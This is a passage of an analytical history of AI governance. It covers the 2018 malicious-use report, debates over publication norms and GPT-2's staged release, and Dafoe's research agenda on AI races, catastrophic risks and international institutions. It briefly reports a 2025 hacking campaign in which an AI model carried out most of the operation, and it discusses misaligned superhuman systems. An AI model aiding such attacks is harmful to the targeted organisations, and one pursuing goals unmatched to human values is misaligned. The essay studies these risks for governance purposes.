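2. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence their priorities, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from older fields such as computer security, including "red teaming", in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses.
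4. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

The first two came from a worry at the workshop that policymakers' ignorance and researchers' reticence would reinforce each other. Researchers might avoid the subject for fear of bad publicity or early regulation, and policymakers would then write worse rules without their help.

GovAI counted coverage of the report in more than 50 outlets. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, called its catalogue of misuses "sometimes lurid". The analyst Jon Collins made a better objection, repeated in Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better*, that the report described many disasters but gave little indication of how likely each one was. That is largely true. The report presented its scenarios as plausible illustrations rather than forecasts, which is honest but gives a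 government with a limited budget little help in choosing between defences against drones and defences against phishing.

### Should researchers publish everything?

The main dispute was over a suggestion listed among the topics for research. Machine learning researchers usually published their methods, and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether work in a few sensitive areas should first go through a risk assessment, in which someone considers what would happen if the capability became widely available and decides how much to release. This need not mean secrecy, because a researcher can publish a rough description, pseudocode, full source code, or a trained model with instructions. Each step lowers the skill needed to reproduce the result.

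They also proposed sharing some work only with trusted organisations, and "central access licensing", in which people use a system on the provider's computers without getting the code. The provider can then limit how fast customers use it and cut off those who break the rules. But this concentrates power in the provider, and some people at the workshop thought such concentration was the biggest threat from AI.

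Futurism argued that restrictions would not keep AI from determined attackers and might hamper people with good intentions. Companies already kept much of their work secret, other researchers struggled to replicate published results, and outsiders needed access to find bias and security flaws. These are good arguments against a general policy of secrecy, but the authors had not proposed one. They conceded that well-resourced attackers could steal code, and hoped mainly to hinder less capable ones. They also warned companies not to use misuse as an excuse for protecting commercial secrets, and asked anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly. They did not provide a way to tell in advance which results were dangerous, and listed that among the open questions.

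The 2018 report named computer security as a field that AI research could borrow from. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and publish once there has been time for a repair. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the comparison can mislead. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but this depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Neither can be taken for granted in AI research. For example, people's willingness to believe a well-written lie can't be patched the way software can. Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report, so the paper partly corrected his own earlier advice.

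### GPT-2 and the question of influence

The argument became practical on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. At first it released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 8% of the full size. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it changed its plan to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, while selected research institutions studied the full model. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

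Researchers disagreed sharply about the decision. In reactions that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility when other groups were doing similar work. Eric Jang thought the decision would be worthwhile if it merely got researchers talking about misuse. A team at the University of Washington soon took nearly the opposite approach with Grover, a model built to generate fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe write that the team thought imitating an attacker would help defenders, and published the code for building the model along with the research. The delay also held up useful work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study in which a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours of getting it, and could have done so months earlier had it been available.

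OpenAI concluded that staged release and partnerships would probably be a foundation of responsible publication, though it was judging its own experiment. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that there had been little to fear.

The 2018 report and OpenAI's GPT-2 decision probably both came from the thinking of the same few people. Clark, Dario Amodei and Brundage helped write both the report and the GPT-2 announcement, by which time Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI. The circumstantial case that the report led to the decision is quite good. When the report came out, OpenAI singled out risk assessment before publication as a possible solution, and a year later it put something very similar into practice. But OpenAI also said in 2018 that it had spent two years working on its internal policies, so it had begun before the Oxford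 workshop or at about the same time. There is no good evidence that OpenAI would have released GPT-2 normally without the report.

The report's effect on the wider discussion is easier to see. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*, cited it as a sign of growing concern about misuse, while describing the field as divided. A later survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked whether research institutions should have a strong norm of discussing the ethics of publication beforehand. Most respondents agreed, and those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority were more likely to do so, though agreeing in a survey doesn't show that they would delay their own papers.

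### How the warnings have held up

February 2023, five years after publication, is the fair date for judging the report. The University of Cambridge's press release for the launch, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred more loosely to the next decade and to "five to ten years".

The warnings about impersonation came true first. Face-swapped videos known as deepfakes spread online in late 2017, while the authors were still writing the report. By 2019 fraudsters had reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy firm. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. In January of that year, automated calls imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. It is much less clear that such political fakes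 have changed the result of a major election.

Automated hacking took longer. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, and the AI carried out most of the operation. This was close to what Brundage and colleagues had described, but it came more than two years after their five-year period ended. Physical attacks have matched their scenarios least. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but they are mainly used by armies and flown by human pilots. No lone attacker is publicly known to have used an autonomous swarm.

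Defenders have gained most in finding and repairing software flaws, an area the authors had been hopeful about. At the final of a new DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, a much better result than the weak performance of 2016. Central access to models has also proved useful. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign and ban the accounts because the attackers were using a model on its servers. A developer cannot monitor a model this way when attackers download it and run it on their own machines.

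## What did the research agenda drafted in 2017 set out to study?

By 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute wanted more people to work on AI strategy, but newcomers had trouble finding out what there was to do. An overview of the field's funding had shown slow growth in such work, and the institute hoped that Brundage's new career guide would attract more people. He wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which published it shortly before 6 June (Wiblin, 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*). In it he estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems of the future. The field had no standard textbook, and researchers had not yet published much of their analysis, so he advised readers to seek out people already working in the field.

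In September 2017 Flynn gave the name "disentanglement research" to a skill that seemed to be missing. According to EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, it means separating out the ideas and questions in an area that still lacks clear concepts and methods. Flynn cited Bostrom as someone good at it. Flynn thought the shortage of such work held up nearly everything else, because until the questions were clearer, even very able volunteers would find little to do and most detailed policy proposals would be premature. Flynn later withdrew this endorsement. In an interview published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe agreed that disentangling was the highest priority, but he thought there were already enough well-defined questions for economists, diplomatic historians and others to start on. In his research agenda, he tried to write them down.

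### From "strategy" to "governance"

The agenda's cover dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. Sandberg's history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) dates the agenda's publication to 2017, but FHI still listed it as unpublished that autumn.

Dafoe presented versions of the material in several talks, and the label changed as he went:

| Date | Occasion | Label |
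|---|---|---|
| By June 2017 | EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference | AI grand strategy |
| Autumn 2017 | FHI's quarterly update | AI Strategy research agenda |
| 26 October 2017 | Oxford's international relations colloquium | The Global Politics of the AI Revolution |
| December 2017 | NIPS | Governing the AI Revolution |
| 25 January 2018 | Stanford | Governing the AI Revolution |
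| 27 August 2018 | Version 1.0 | AI Governance |

The agenda's structure also changed. In Boston, Dafoe treated governance as one topic within strategy, alongside arms races, military uses and economic nationalism. A draft from that September divided AI strategy into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. By the time of the NIPS talk, the policy cluster, which was about crafting actual policies, was gone. The slides for Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution* defined an "AI governance problem" that covered the whole field, though "AI governance" was still the name of one cluster. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of the Stanford talk, has the same definition and uses the term in both ways. The published version removed the ambiguity by renaming the third cluster "AI ideal governance". Dafoe used the published title for his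 talk when he returned to the Oxford colloquium in October 2018.

He does not seem to have explained the change, and in the interview he used "strategy", "governance" and "politics" more or less interchangeably. "Governance" has some advantages. "Strategy" suggests a player trying to win, which is awkward in a document that warns against races, and political scientists already had a literature on global governance.

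### The problem and the four risks

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) defined the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure, as far as possible, that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. Unlike AI safety, this work is about the people and organisations that build and use the systems, and whether they have the incentives, time and training to do so for everyone's benefit.

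To show why the problem might be urgent, Dafoe described a hypothetical laboratory. In a year's time, its leaders conclude that with a big push they could probably reach new superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These might include hacking, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capability will come first or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. Dafoe argued that the laboratory and governments would need to have worked out much of their response before this situation arose.

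He listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

1. Totalitarian governments could become much harder to remove, because of better surveillance, lie detection and manipulation, and because autonomous weapons don't refuse to fire on a crowd.
2. Great powers could go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. One might attack because it feared losing its position, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
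3. Someone could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
4. Competition could erode what people care about, as each actor repeatedly gives up some of its values to keep up with the others.

The fourth risk is the least familiar, and could arise without a tyrant, a war or a malfunction. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. From this he concluded that the right institutions are plausibly close to "a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. "Sufficient" is hard to reconcile with his discussion of safety, where he took seriously the view that making a superintelligence safe is nearly impossible. If that view is right, good institutions would be enough only if they could also stop people from building one.

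### The three clusters

Dafoe explained the division by comparing the field to building a new city. Building one requires finding out the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might obstruct each other (politics), and drawing up a plan worth agreeing on (ideal governance).

A central question in the technical cluster is how much money, time, talent and computing power a given level of safety requires, a relationship Dafoe called a "safety production function". On the easy view, developers can prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10% of the cost of the system. On the medium view it takes 10 to 100%, and on the hard view more than the cost of the system itself. The NIPS slides added the question of whether safety work can run in parallel with development or has to wait until the end. A developer that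 can work on safety throughout loses little time, but if it needs two years with the finished system, its rivals have those two years to catch up.

The same cluster covers how suddenly AI might improve. Dafoe illustrated one possibility with the function f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which progress depends on whichever of three inputs is scarcest. If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0 and Y and Z seem useless, but when X rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. In AI, X might be a missing algorithm, while Y and Z might be large stocks of data and computing power. In the interview he added that training a system could take millions of times more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first general AI might be able to run millions of copies on the same machines.

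One question in AI politics was whether researchers could anticipate sudden shifts in public opinion. Dafoe cited Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as a precedent. US intelligence had followed Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very important. But within months the launch had led the government to reorient its technology policy and create the research agency now known as DARPA. Dafoe thought the nearest equivalent for AI so far was AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, though mainly in countries where people esteem the game. He suggested studying groups that had already experienced job losses or new kinds of surveillance, since their reactions might show how a larger public would respond.

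Ideal governance is the most speculative cluster, and Dafoe called it the least developed. One of its questions is which arrangement could prevent catastrophic uses of AI while limiting people's freedom as little as possible. He thought safety might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. But a body with such powers could become tyrannical, which is the first of his four risks. He described this as a tension between security and autonomy, and did not claim to resolve it.

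### Why a race might make AI less safe

The argument about races links the three clusters. If being first, or merely ahead, could bring very large gains, developers have a reason to give up other things, including safety, to improve their chances. This is particularly worrying because of a conjecture Dafoe had mentioned in Boston, that aligning an AI system with human values may be fairly easy if developers have time to test the final version, and almost impossible if they don't.

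Dafoe gave no numbers, but an invented example shows the logic. Two equally matched laboratories can each test a system fully or skip the tests. A tested system is safe, while an untested one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each laboratory 200. Being first is worth 100 if there is no disaster, and being second is worth nothing. A laboratory that skips the tests always beats one that doesn't, and otherwise each has an even chance. The expected results for one laboratory are:

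| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 50 | −20 |
| It skips the tests | 70 | 25 |

Each side does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. But if both skip it, each expects 25, whereas each could have had 50 if both had tested. The table does not include the rest of the world, which would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

The example also shows why the size of the lead might matter. A laboratory so far ahead that it would win even after testing expects 100 if it tests and 70 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to hurry. Dafoe considered it plausible that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asked whether this holds in general, and cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If it does hold, he wrote, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities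 from spreading. That would count against scientific openness, and it goes further than the cautious proposals on publication in the misuse report.

He responded to the danger mostly by proposing research. He wanted models of AI races, comparisons with nuclear arms races and with slower changes such as electrification, and studies of how states might avoid a race or end one. He also conjectured that, to cooperate, states need a strong common interest, some trust, a shared idea of what compliance means, a quick way to verify it, little danger if the other side cheats, and weak incentives to cheat. He thought the last four conditions were poorly met in the case of AI. The common interest might be strong, he thought, if governments came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's existence. He also thought the "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West would help,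 which was optimistic given that the same document mentions Trump's trade war.

Dafoe described four possible international bodies, in order of strength:

- a safety agency that sets standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing
- a body that also verifies compliance and authorises sanctions, on the model of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency
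- a body that can enforce the rules itself
- an authority that controls the technology directly and has a monopoly on it

The last resembles the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe blamed the plan's failure largely on Stalin, so he did not take it as proof that such control can never work. But he thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. AI is far more useful to the economy, and developers can often turn a system built for a harmless task to a dangerous one. Inspectors of nuclear programmes, by contrast, can concentrate on a few activities that make little sense except as steps towards a bomb.

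### The companion paper on superintelligence

For the values that institutions should serve, Dafoe relied on the working paper that he, Bostrom and Flynn had first released in December 2016. Its original title referred to "policy desiderata" for machine superintelligence, and the 2018 version was titled *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. The "vector field" is the set of directions in which people with different starting points should move if superintelligence is coming. To find those directions, the three asked which considerations should then carry more weight than usual, but they did not propose a complete policy.

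The desiderata Dafoe lists include fast progress, AI safety, the ability to stabilise the world if necessary, and the avoidance of turbulence. Others concern who gains, such as universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity. The rest concern how people decide: thinking from first principles, wisdom, speed and decisiveness, and adaptability. Several of these conflict. Fast progress may leave less time for safety, and a body that can act decisively may not give many people a say.

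The most practical idea Dafoe took from the paper is that it may be possible to get firms or countries to promise now to share enormous future gains from advanced AI, even though they would refuse once they had the money. They might agree now because nobody yet knows who will own the gains, people care less about money they might receive decades from now, and an extra billion means little to someone who already has many. The difficulty is making the promise binding on whoever becomes rich.

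### Objections and replies

The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, which is the most obvious objection to it. Dafoe wrote in the preface that this focus did not necessarily mean such risks were probable, or even the most important. He had good reasons for writing more about risks than opportunities, such as that risks are often more urgent and markets are less likely to deal with them. But his only reason for choosing extreme risks over smaller ones was that he was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, which explains the choice but will not persuade anyone else. He gave a better reply in the interview, where he argued that a risk one can't confidently rule out deserves some research, and that even the AI of 2017, if used more widely, could cause mass unemployment or expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends.

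A related worry is that the agenda neglects harms AI was already causing. It covers inequality, job losses and surveillance but gives little space to biased algorithms, although at NIPS Dafoe had included hiring, loans, policing and justice among the near-term challenges. In the agenda he used Google's crude fix for a racist image-labelling error mainly to show that local patches would not scale. Brundage's estimate partly justifies this focus, since if over 90% of AI policy work was about nearer problems, a document on the remainder was reasonable. But Dafoe was defining a field as well as choosing a topic, and a newcomer could easily conclude that discrimination by existing systems fell outside that field. His later definition was broader. In *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe (2022) applied the term to the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy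 AI, omitted the word "advanced", and argued for an expansive scope.

The agenda could encourage the race it warns about. Brundage had cautioned in his guide that people could make an arms race more likely by promoting AI as a source of strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation. In the interview, Dafoe pointed out that a state may start racing merely because it believes others are. He also complained about the attention given to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which Putin had made, apparently off the cuff, while talking to Russian students about their science projects. The agenda cites work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm that race language can do. But Dafoe also wrote of "extreme power and wealth" for those who possess advanced AI, and asked how a leading team could keep its lead. A defence official could take those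 passages as a case for going faster. There is no good evidence that any did, and it would be difficult to study races without discussing what people might gain from them.

The agenda was close to effective altruism. Dafoe named the movement in the preface, recommended its usual test for choosing problems (whether they are important, tractable and neglected), and gave special thanks to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the program's main funder. People who share assumptions may not notice which questions they have left out. But Dafoe also took the work to political scientists at Oxford and Stanford and to machine learning researchers, and he urged the field to recruit experts on institutions instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

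Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the agenda only partly solved the problem it was meant to solve, which was that newcomers did not know which questions to take up. In the preface, Dafoe warned them not to expect strong advice on priorities. He admitted that the document could feel like a "firehose", that it went beyond his expertise in places, and that getting to know the field could still take months. He suggested starting with whichever questions "most grab you", because nobody yet knew which problems mattered most and it made sense to match people to questions that suited their skills. This left part of Flynn's bottleneck in place, since the agenda listed the questions without identifying which ones had to be answered before the rest could be.

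### The agenda and GovAI's work in late 2026

GovAI now lists eight focus areas: threat modelling, risk management, the economics of AI, regulation of frontier AI, geopolitics, adoption by militaries and governments, technical governance, and "frontier research" on how capabilities may develop. Much of the technical landscape now falls under threat modelling and frontier research. From AI politics, GovAI has kept military power, relations between the United States and China, and AI's effects on labour markets and competition.

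The additions mostly concern decisions that companies and governments already face. GovAI's researchers ask how AI companies should decide whether to release a system, what outside evaluators and auditors should do, and which existing regulations need amending or removing. They also study what stops government agencies from adopting AI, a question Dafoe barely discussed.

No item on GovAI's list clearly corresponds to ideal governance, public opinion, the survival of democracy or the values that a global system should serve. The list comes from a short web page, though, and people at GovAI may still work on these topics. On international competition, Dafoe devoted a section to avoiding or ending a race, while GovAI now asks both which forms of cooperation are viable and how effective different strategies of competition will be.
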